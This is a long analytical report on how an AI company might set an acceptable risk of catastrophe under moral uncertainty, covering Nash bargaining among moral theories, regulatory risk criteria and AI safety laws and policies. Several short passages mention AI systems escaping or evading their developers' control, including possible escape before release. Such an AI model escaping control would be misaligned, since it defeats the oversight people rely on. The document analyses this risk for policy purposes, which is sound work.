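Let uᵢ be the value of an option according to theory i, and cᵢ the credence in that theory. Let dᵢ be the value, according to the same theory, of whatever happens if the parties fail to agree. This fallback is the disagreement point. The formula first rules out every option that is worse than the fallback on any theory. Among the rest, lotteries included, it picks the option with the highest value of

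Πᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^cᵢ

The formula raises each theory's gain over the fallback to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. A product is small if one of its factors is close to zero, so the formula favors options that improve on the fallback under every theory. It also doesn't require the theories to share a common scale of value. If every value on the future-generations view were a thousand times as large, the product for every option would grow by the same factor and the ranking would not change. Splitting a view into identical versions does not change the ranking either.

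Suppose that if the views in the example fail to agree, the result is a lottery over each view's favorite option, with the values just calculated. The delayed release improves on the lottery by 0.16, 0.39 and 0.19 on the three views. Immediate release is worse than the lottery on two views, and not releasing is worse than the lottery on the third, so the formula rules both out. The delayed release also beats every lottery among the three options.

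Both views can still gain from the deal if some of its terms change. The existing-people view gains as long as the delayed release is worth more than 0.57 on that view, and the rights view gains as long as the release is worth more than 0.43 on its own scale. A much longer delay might lower the first value below 0.57, and dropping public approval might lower the second below 0.43.

Without the middle option, there would be nothing to bargain over. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if there are only two options and two opposed theories, and the fallback is as bad for each theory as its worse option, the formula selects a lottery that splits the probability between the options in proportion to the credence behind each. The same holds for the three views in the running example. If the company can only release a system with a 1% risk or cancel it, the formula gives release a probability of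 40%. If the risk is between one in a million and 0.1%, the probability is 70%. The formula therefore doesn't give the company a limit on risk, and drawing lots is a strange way to decide whether to endanger everybody.

Lotteries also weaken the argument that bargaining is good at finding compromises. Newberry and Ord point out that expected choiceworthiness tends toward extreme options. Suppose each of two theories assigns 1 to its own top option and 0 to the other theory's, while a third option scores 0.45 on both. Expected choiceworthiness never picks the third option, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. Rejecting this compromise is defensible, because a coin toss between the two extremes has an expected score of 0.5 on both theories.

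Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can divide a donation between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare but is unsure how the two compare morally. Many people in his position want to split the money, and the Nash formula can justify this. But tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause scores just as well, because the formula depends only on the average value according to each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin.

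The same thing could happen with a release. If the delayed release were worth only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, a fair coin toss between releasing now and never releasing would have the same average values, so the two options would score equally under the formula. A defender could reply that the coin toss is then no worse than the delayed release on any of the views. That reply is consistent, but the result should make bargaining less attractive to anyone who favors it because it seems cautious.

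### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a Moral Parliament Tool for deciding how to divide money between charitable projects. Users fill a parliament with worldviews that differ on questions such as whose welfare counts, how much future people matter and how much risk is acceptable. The tool scores 19 hypothetical projects according to each worldview, then combines the scores using the method the user picks.

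In one test, the team modeled the effective altruism community using a 2019 survey of its members. Utilitarians of various kinds got two-thirds of the seats. The parliament had to divide money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Preventing catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
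| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Several areas, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

In the moral marketplace, each worldview spends its own share of the budget. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a related approach in which theories receive resources in proportion to credence and then negotiate. Ranked choice voting always gives everything to one project, so we can learn little from its result about how it would handle a mixture. Rethink Priorities assumed that each project does less good per dollar as it gets more money, which partly explains why the money was spread across projects, but found the same general pattern without that assumption.

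The results also depend on the scale of a project's benefits. The Cassandra Fund, one of the projects, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. In a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the team multiplied its scale by ten, the first two methods favored it, but approval voting still did not. Changing the units of a whole theory does not affect the result of Nash bargaining, but changing how much good one project does compared with the others can.

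The scores are rough, and the team found it hard to agree on them even for a teaching tool. The test is better evidence about the methods than about charities. Like van de Poel's lockdown example, it shows how much the results depend on the choice of method. Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, argues that the evidence for any particular way of handling moral uncertainty is weak.

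### Conditions instead of a single number

A company can easily divide a budget in proportion to its credence in each theory, but it can't release 40% of a system to reflect a credence of 0.4. The delegates therefore have to bargain over when and how the company releases the whole system.

Each group will ask for whatever matters most to its own view and is easiest for the others to accept. Further safety work is an obvious demand for the future-generations delegates. The existing-people delegates would lose fairly little by agreeing to it, since a year's delay reduces each person's chance of benefiting by only about two percentage points. The rights delegates may care most about giving the public a say. Unlike the break-even formula, a parliament can make consent one of the terms. A developer using this method would probably end up with a list of conditions, such as a trial with vetted hospitals,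 a safety target and an outside body with a veto.

The safety target is still a probability, or a stand-in for one, but the delegates settle it together with everything else and may accept a looser target in return for a longer trial. Two systems from the same company could then have different risk limits even though the company's moral credences had not changed. This flexibility makes good deals possible, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has relaxed its standards.

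Public approval would involve actual people as well as imaginary delegates. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that giving everyone a say creates a real-life moral parliament, which protects against one wrong theory controlling everything. However, a real assembly would represent theories according to how many people hold them, and a popular theory isn't necessarily likely to be true.

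### If the delegates fail to agree

The formula can't run without a disagreement point, and changing it can reverse the company's decision.

| If the delegates fail to agree | Fallback values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery over each view's favorite | 0.64, 0.51, 0.51 | Delayed release |
| Each view gets the value of its worst option | 0, 0, 0 | Delayed release |
| No release | 0, 0.8, 1 | No release |
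| Immediate release | 1, 0, 0 | Immediate release |

If failure to agree means no release, the rights delegates would drop from 1 to 0.7 by accepting the delayed release, so they block it. If failure to agree means immediate release, the existing-people delegates would drop from 1 to 0.8, so they block it instead. In both cases, the other two groups would gain from the deal.

Even a view with a credence of one in a million can block a deal in this way, because the formula rules out any option that is worse than the fallback on any theory in the negotiation. A theory gains control through a favorable fallback rather than through enormous stakes, which can give it control under expected choiceworthiness. In a later version of their paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) accordingly claim only that bargaining seems "somewhat less prone"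 to fanaticism.

A company that needs nobody's permission will release its system on the planned date unless someone stops it, while a company that legally needs approval will keep its system in the laboratory until it gets it. If companies used what would actually happen as the fallback, two of them with the same credences and the same system could reach opposite decisions because they worked under different laws. Whether the law should put the burden on those who want a release or on those who oppose it is a moral question too, and companies using the formula this way would take the existing answer for granted.

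Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that the bargaining is only metaphorical, so there may be no fact about what would happen without agreement. The task is to find a disagreement point that gives sensible results. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes two suggestions. One is the lottery over favorites, since that is what the delegates would expect if nobody traded votes. The other is the conduct of a typical person, who is kind to family, tells white lies and doesn't murder anyone. The equivalent of typical conduct for a frontier AI company is hard to identify.

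Using each theory's worst option removes its power to block, because no option can be worse for it. But then the result can depend on options nobody would choose. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is choosing between grant applications, torn between a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. One application, for pointless experiments on rats, is far worse than the rest on the second theory and no better on the first. On their figures, with equal credences, adding this application changes the winner from a disease eradication project to cash transfers for the poor. To fix this, they suggest ignoring any option that another option beats on one theory and at least equals on the rest.

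The lottery over favorites is the easiest fallback for an AI company to defend. Before the bargaining starts, it gives each view influence in proportion to its credence, and it gives no extra advantage to the side that the law or the release schedule already favors. It still depends on which options the company has listed.

### Strategic delegates

Delegates who bargain can also cheat. After everyone has agreed to the delayed release, each existing-people delegate could break the agreement and raise the supposed chance of an immediate release by one percentage point. Delegates might also misreport their preferences, or threaten to vote for a terrible option unless the others make concessions.

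Newberry and Ord think we can set aside misreporting by stipulation, just as we stipulate that delegates believe in the lottery. Bostrom also wanted to forbid blackmail, in a comment that *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes, but he had no full account of what would count as blackmail. In clear cases, we can ask whether delegates would vote the way they say even if they had no one to influence. The existing-people delegates may say they will vote for immediate release if the delay is too long, because they would do so anyway. The future-generations delegates may not threaten to vote for it, since they think it is the worst option and would only be trying to frighten the others.

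These replies work for imaginary delegates, but real people have to speak for them. If the person representing the existing-people view valued the delayed release at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the deal would fail. An executive who wanted an early release might easily believe the lower number.

Rights theories are especially hard to represent in a parliament. If their delegates drop an objection to this release in return for stricter rules on a later one, they trade one group's protection for another's, which many rights theorists say nobody may do. Rethink Priorities concedes that deontologists might behave differently from consequentialists there. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also assume that every theory ranks gambles by their expected value, so their formula cannot represent a view on which it is wrong to average over risks to other people's lives.

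A company could let some delegates refuse to trade. Their influence would then depend on the method the parliament uses to decide. Rethink Priorities considers delegates who think no increase in income can make up for the loss of a life. These delegates have very little influence if the parliament takes the median of everyone's values, but they could have much more under approval voting, expected choiceworthiness or a rule that focuses on the worst result.

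### Which decisions to settle together

Bargaining works best when the delegates can trade across issues. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a new system now or in a year, and whether to spend a fixed budget on giving hospitals free access to its current models or on defenses against engineered pandemics. It has 50% credence in each of the existing-people and future-generations views. The values in the table are invented. The first value in each cell is for the existing-people view, and the second is for the future-generations view.

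| Budget | Release now | Release in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Free access for hospitals | 10, −10 | 8, 8 |
| Pandemic defenses | −8, −8 | −10, 10 |

With worst outcomes as the fallback, a company that takes the decisions separately has to toss a coin for each. It then has a one-in-four chance of releasing the system now and spending the money on pandemic defenses, which is bad on both views. If it takes the decisions together, the existing-people delegates can accept the delay in return for the hospital program, and the result is worth 8 on each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same pattern in a case where Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and also whether to give money to help the homeless or to reduce extinction risk.

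Taking more decisions together makes better deals possible but harder to work out, which Newberry and Ord call a dilemma. A parliament that meets separately for each decision can produce a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. Settling a lifetime of choices in a single session avoids this, but nobody could carry out the calculation. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense, and calling the parliament for decisions with serious moral stakes and reasonably clear options. They also think it may be easier to get a rough idea of what a parliament would decide than to estimate expected choiceworthiness.

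Common sense leaves a company much freedom in deciding which issues to group together. It could combine a dangerous release with a popular medical program to get both approved, or separate them if the release would pass more easily alone. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem when the theories agree that two issues are independent, because scoring them separately gives the same result as scoring them together.

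When there is only one decision, the delegates have nothing to trade, so those representing a slightly more probable theory can impose an option that is disastrous according to the other theory, as can happen under My Favorite Theory. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests that the delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, and agree on a policy for all of them. An AI company could do something similar by fixing its release conditions for a class of systems before it trains any of them, when nobody yet knows which product the conditions will delay.

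Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively conclude that expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. In the 2019 version of their paper, their main objections are to how the bargaining formula treats lotteries and to its dependence on which decisions are grouped together. They say the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining is concern about fanaticism. The version of expected choiceworthiness they favor puts the theories on a common scale, for example by giving them equal variance. A company that takes their advice no longer has to choose a disagreement point, but it must choose which outcomes or options to measure the variance over.

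## Comparing the limit with the criteria regulators use

The company in the running example could arrive at a limit anywhere from one in a million to 50%, depending on how it combines its moral views. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aircraft face a narrower version of the same problem, and they have published figures for how much risk of death they will tolerate. They didn't set these figures with human extinction in mind, so a company can't simply copy them. But each figure reflects a moral idea, and we can work out what the same idea would mean for AI.

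### Protecting each person

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask anyone to reduce them further. People tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of the benefits, as long as whoever creates the risks keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

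The top region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on whom someone else imposes the risk. Below one in a million a year, a risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. For comparison, HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

These limits are based on individual protection. Everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of safety, so benefits to other people can't justify exceeding the limits. Rights-based views don't supply a cut-off themselves, but here a regulator has set one. It is loose, though. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite", because they are based on the activities that are hardest to control. Actual risks are often far lower. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, and in the years before that, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million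 members of the public a year.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk is also 1 in 10,000, so the system is just within the public limit. The expected number of deaths is 800,000 a year, and the chance of extinction over a century is about 1%. Like *ex ante* contractualism, the limit applies to each person's risk separately, so it is the same whether the people at risk are a single family living beside a factory or the whole of humanity.

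HSE doesn't rely on individual limits alone, partly for this reason. It accepts that a risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable in total. Public concern can also lead to stricter regulation than the risk figures alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licenses for companies that run adventure activities. The past death rate from these activities was low, and licensing is normally used for things like explosives and nuclear installations, but a public consultation supported the change.

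### Preventing large disasters

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk intolerable if a major industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after some improvements.

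The moral idea here is aversion to large disasters. To extend it to other numbers of deaths, regulators draw a line on a graph that plots the yearly frequency F of accidents killing at least N people against N, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On a line with a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was for inspectors of major chemical sites and is now withdrawn, treated the 50-death criterion as a point on such a line. This gives

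F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

For 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year. For eight billion deaths, it is 0.01 divided by eight billion, or about 1.25 in a trillion. The individual limit would allow a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 80 million times higher, although both figures are based on the same regulator's criteria.

A slope of −1 gives large disasters no extra weight. N times F is always 0.01, so the limit falls only in proportion to the number of deaths. A slope of −2 would give large disasters extra weight and lower the limit for extinction to about one in 10²⁰. HSE moved in the opposite direction, telling inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. The line also counts only the people who would die. Someone who holds the total view would want a much lower limit for extinction than for any disaster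 that leaves survivors.

The figure of 1.25 in a trillion comes from extending HSE's 50-death criterion by a factor of 160 million, to eight billion deaths, and is not an official British limit for extinction. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines, and warns that the 50-death criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

The line also leaves out how much good the activity does. Ministers decided what risk was tolerable for one industrial area, given its benefits. If an AI system did as much good as a million such areas, someone who weighs total benefits against total harms could accept a million times as much risk, or about 1.25 in a million per year. But HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". If extinction is one of them, the line should not be extended that far.

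Regulators disagree even about disasters much smaller than extinction. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, a British figure for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels. The two figures differ by a factor of 100,000.

### Reducing risk until it costs too much

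Even when a risk is below the limit, British law expects employers to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five employees from bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

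ALARP compares total costs with total benefits, but weights the comparison in favor of safety. A measure that costs £2 million and brings £1 million of benefits would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but may still be compulsory under ALARP. HSE has no formula for how far costs must exceed benefits before a measure is no longer required, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb. A measure can be required at a cost of up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public.

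The earlier rule for delaying a release was to wait if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the stakes, is worth more than the cost of waiting. If k is the factor for gross disproportion, the ALARP version is to wait when

k(p₀ − p₁)(b + l) > c

In the invented case with a gain of 1 and a loss of 999, six more months of safety work cut the risk from 0.05% to 0.02%, which was worth 0.3. With a factor of ten, the company would have to wait even if the loss from delay were 3, three times the value of a successful release, so in practice it would always have to wait.

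ALARP can require expensive precautions against risks far too small to measure. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. If the same figure applied to all eight billion people, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion would be worth about £13 million. A company required to spend up to ten times the value of a reduction in risk would then have to spend up to £132 million on this one.

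A high factor makes most sense when the company bears the cost of safety. But if patients die because a delay keeps a new drug from them, applying a factor of ten would mean counting one death from AI as equal to ten from disease. HSE considers such trade-offs separately, because a measure against one danger can increase another. For example, banning a solvent may lead factories to use a more hazardous one. The factor shouldn't apply to deaths caused by a delay, because they should count as a risk of delaying and not as an ordinary cost.

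Timing also affects the cost. HSE points out that refusing permission for new houses near a chemical plant is relatively cheap, while making an existing neighborhood safer is expensive. Similarly, a company can usually add safeguards more cheaply before a release than after millions of customers depend on the system. A precaution that is reasonably practicable before release may therefore be grossly disproportionate a year later.

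Most employers don't have to calculate any of this, because they can follow established good practice. If a new technology has none, the employer has to compare risk with sacrifice. But where the possible consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure, according to its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*. This may be the most useful part of the British approach for frontier AI, where those arguments are unusually weak.

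### Adding little to the risks people already face

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety goals for US nuclear power plants compare the risk from a plant with the other risks people face. For an average person living near a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in any other accident. The chance of dying from a cancer the plant causes should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying from any other cancer. In practice, these limits are usually taken to be 5 in 10 million a year for accidents and 2 in a million a year for cancer.

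The goals are not regulations, but the NRC has used them in deciding whether existing plants need new safety features. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to NRC (1998).

Like the British individual limits, the goals limit the risk to each person, regardless of how many people there are. If extinction had to meet the goal for accidents, its probability could be as high as 5 in 10 million a year, or an expected 4,000 deaths a year. The goal is also tied to other risks, so if Americans became twice as likely to die in other accidents, a reactor could become twice as dangerous and still meet it. An AI company that used the same approach could take more risk because the world had become more dangerous, perhaps because of its competitors' systems.

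Yearly averages can also hide short periods of danger. NRC gives the example of mid-loop operation, when a shut-down reactor has a reduced coolant level and the risk can be much higher for a short time. It suggests that such periods may need their own numerical goal. Much of the danger from an AI system may likewise come soon after its release. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control in its first week, and none afterwards, has an average risk of only one in ten million a year over a decade.

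### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each possible catastrophic failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. For failures that would seriously injure or kill only a few people other than the crew, the figure is about one in ten million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the first figure comes from an overall target of less than one accident per ten million hours. A large aircraft may have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

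The standard requires worse failures to be rarer, which reflects an aversion to disasters, but its worst category covers any failure that kills two or more people. The same limit therefore applies whether an accident kills two people on an airliner or all 400. Extinction would also fall in that category, so the standard can't reflect how much worse it is.

People who quote the one-in-a-billion figure for AI also need to account for its unit, the flight hour. A system that runs all year operates for 8,760 hours, so at one in a billion per hour its yearly risk is about 1 in 114,000. If a million copies ran all year and each was allowed that risk, the expected number of catastrophes would be almost nine a year. A separate hourly allowance for each aircraft makes sense because one crash doesn't destroy the rest of the fleet and each flight brings its own benefits, whereas any one of a million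 AI systems could cause human extinction.

Another part of the standard is easier to apply to AI. With narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't accept that a catastrophe is improbable enough if a single failure could cause it, and it generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as sufficient proof. An AI developer could adopt the single-failure rule without estimating any probability. A system would violate the rule if only one filter stood between a terrorist and instructions for making a pandemic virus, however reliable the company thought the filter was.

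The table shows what happens if we extend each criterion to extinction. These figures are calculations, not limits that any regulator has endorsed.

| Criterion | Main moral idea | Yearly extinction risk it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for the public | Individual protection | 1 in 10,000 |
| FAA standard for one catastrophic failure | Aversion to disasters, up to two deaths | About 1 in 114,000 for one system running all year |
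| HSE boundary for broadly acceptable risk | Individual protection | 1 in a million |
| NRC goal for accidental deaths | Individual protection | 1 in 2 million |
| HSE line through 50 deaths, with a slope of −1 | Aversion to disasters | 1.25 in a trillion |
| ALARP | Aggregate cost and benefit, weighted toward safety | No fixed figure |

Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but if they copied that figure from one another, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Averaging the regulators' limits, or looking for a consensus among them, would therefore be a mistake.

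Shipping regulators used a method that is more useful for AI. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators estimated how much benefit society gets from aviation, which has a good safety record, for each death it tolerates. They measured the benefit by company revenue and applied the ratio to ships. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society tolerates one expected death per $1 billion of revenue. An AI company with annual revenue of $100 billion could then cause 100 expected deaths a year, which for extinction is an annual probability of about one in 80 million. Like the break-even formula, this method allows a more beneficial technology to carry more risk. But revenue is a poor measure of the benefit from scientific advances that everyone can use for free, and the method assumes that benefits to some people can make up for deaths among others.

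### What AI law requires

Three sets of rules deal directly with how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, and none of them sets a probability.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for accepting risk and to apply them before a release. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the criteria must include a safety margin in case a model becomes more capable after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it or not go ahead.

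The company chooses the criteria itself. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it may express a risk as a probability range combined with an amount of damage in euros, or only as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different probabilities of the same catastrophe. The company must still give its reasons for going ahead, which is close to van de Poel's requirement that decision-makers state the moral reasons for their decisions.

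California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must take one of several forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks and what thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities.

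HSE's criterion also begins at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. SB 53 has only the words "foreseeable and material", which describe the risks a developer must consider but don't set a level of risk at which it must stop. A developer could estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe, describe its safeguards accurately and release the model without exceeding any numerical limit in the law. Like the FAA's category for catastrophic failures, SB 53's definition doesn't distinguish extinction from an accident just above the threshold.

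In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which originally prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people. This standard also set no numerical limit, but it would have let courts consider whether a risk was too high, much as British courts do under ALARP. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the definition of catastrophic risk into line with California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

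### The case for a number

Lawmakers could add a probability to any of these definitions. Koessler and colleagues favor giving risk thresholds a role, partly because these apply directly to harm, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on preventing one death from a cyberattack while neglecting a cheaper way to prevent ten from a virus. Koessler and colleagues admit that estimating and comparing risks would be enough to avoid this mistake, even without a limit.

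A limit does more to make companies act on their estimates. A company that has nearly finished a system has strong incentives to judge whatever risk it finds acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes this harder. A limit also leaves the company free to choose its safety measures. This suits a fast-changing technology, because a law requiring a particular safeguard could soon be out of date.

The main argument against a numerical limit is still that the estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and society's weak points. These problems are smaller in aviation. An engineer can test how often a valve fails and combine the results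 for several independent valves, but nobody can test how often a new AI system would cause a global catastrophe.

A limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate separate steps, such as the chance that a terrorist acquires a pathogen and the chance that they manage to release it. This makes it harder for one person to adjust the result, but it doesn't help if everyone's estimates are too low. If five assessors each halve the probability of their own step, the final estimate is 32 times too low. Fixing the limit in advance therefore only partly helps, because a company can still choose the estimate it compares with the limit.

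Another objection is that general-purpose AI has so many uses that its developer can't foresee or be responsible for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, for example by focusing on large disasters where no other company stands between the developer and the harm. They also accept that choosing a limit requires hard moral judgments, but companies already make these judgments implicitly.

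They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds. Using thresholds only to inform decisions is a sensible compromise while risk estimates are poor. Its weakness is that a company can exceed a threshold and still go ahead with the release, so the veto matters more than where the threshold is set.

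### Numbers people have proposed

In December 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies for proof that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, which he described as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. If losing control meant extinction, the expected deaths would be 80 a year. Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter than HSE's individual limit for the public, but 8,000 times looser than the line through 50 deaths.

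Russell's limit of one in 100 million is also 50 times as strict as the US goal for accidental deaths near a reactor. But that goal covers accidents that threaten people nearby, while a loss of control of AI might kill everyone. Someone averse to disasters could therefore think one in 100 million is too high, while someone who counts only people now alive, and expects AI to extend their lives greatly, would think it far too low. Because Russell's figure doesn't follow from any one moral theory, it is best understood as a demand that AI companies meet a standard of proof similar to that of a mature industry.

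An older limit did concern the end of the world. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the first atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to make a similar calculation before they build superintelligence. Compton's limit applied to one wartime decision. A company that applied it separately to each of 50 independent releases would accept a total risk of up to about 1 in 6,700.

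### What is still missing

Ziosi and colleagues describe several problems that would remain even if everyone agreed on a numerical limit. One is that companies' safety frameworks mostly judge each danger separately, so the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could each be within the limit while their total exceeds it. Nobody has settled how to combine such risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

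Older industries sometimes let a reduction in one risk make up for an increase in another. This is reasonable if only the total number of expected deaths matters. A company could then accept a slightly higher risk from cyberattacks in return for a much lower risk of a pandemic. But the two dangers may threaten different people, and many rights theorists would object to the trade. Combining the risks therefore requires a moral choice as well as better statistics.

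Some harms are also hard to express as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues mention discrimination and human rights violations, which don't fit easily into a calculation of likelihood and severity. For loss of control, there are no historical data for estimating how often it would occur. Combining these harms into a single score could make an estimate look far more precise than it is.

In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and it is the same for every manufacturer. AI companies apply different thresholds in different ways, and Ziosi and colleagues find that they often leave out the safety margins that the EU code requires. A margin can change whether a company should release a system. If the company's limit is 0.1% and it thinks its estimates could be ten times too low, it should release the system only if the estimated risk is below 0.01%.

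Companies also use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how they decide when to do this. A limit that applies only to public releases would not cover any catastrophe that begins inside the company. This may matter little for biological weapons, since few employees are likely to be terrorists, but it matters a great deal for loss of control, because a system could escape before the company decides whether to release it.

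## Finding the limits implied by AI companies' safety policies

The laws on frontier AI leave each developer to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The largest developers publish safety policies, but these rarely contain a probability of catastrophe. Anyone who wants to know what limit a company works to has to infer it, and five questions help:

1. What triggers action? Usually it is a capability threshold. That shows when the company will add safeguards, but not how much risk it will accept once they are in place.
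2. Does the policy contain a probability, and of what? A 5% failure rate in a test is not a 5% risk of catastrophe.
3. What does the company compare the risk with? It may consider all the risk from its systems, or only what they add to the risk from competitors.
4. Do benefits count? If they do, there is no fixed limit, because a more useful system may carry more risk.
5. Who decides, and what happens if they disagree? As with the disagreement point in bargaining, the side that prefers the fallback has the stronger position.

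### "Acceptable levels" without a number

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023 and has revised it eight times. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

The triggers were capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model with that ability needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it would treat the model as if it were above it, which gave the policy a margin of safety.

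But Anthropic never said what level of risk was acceptable. It said the required safeguards were intended to reduce risk to acceptable levels, which implies only that the acceptable risk was whatever remained once the safeguards were working. The list of attackers the safeguards didn't have to stop is more informative. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. It therefore accepted the risk of such a theft, but gave no estimate of it.

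Anthropic said it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier AI when it designed the standards, but more useful models didn't get looser standards. The standards accounted for competitors only through an exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's systems would then add little to the risk.

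### Weighing risks against benefits

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

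Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

This argument works only if the company makes its competitors' systems less dangerous or makes the world better able to cope with them, and Anthropic believes it does both. Competitors' recklessness isn't enough because, as the break-even formula showed, the danger from competitors doesn't raise the risk a company may accept if the company's own system is a separate source of danger.

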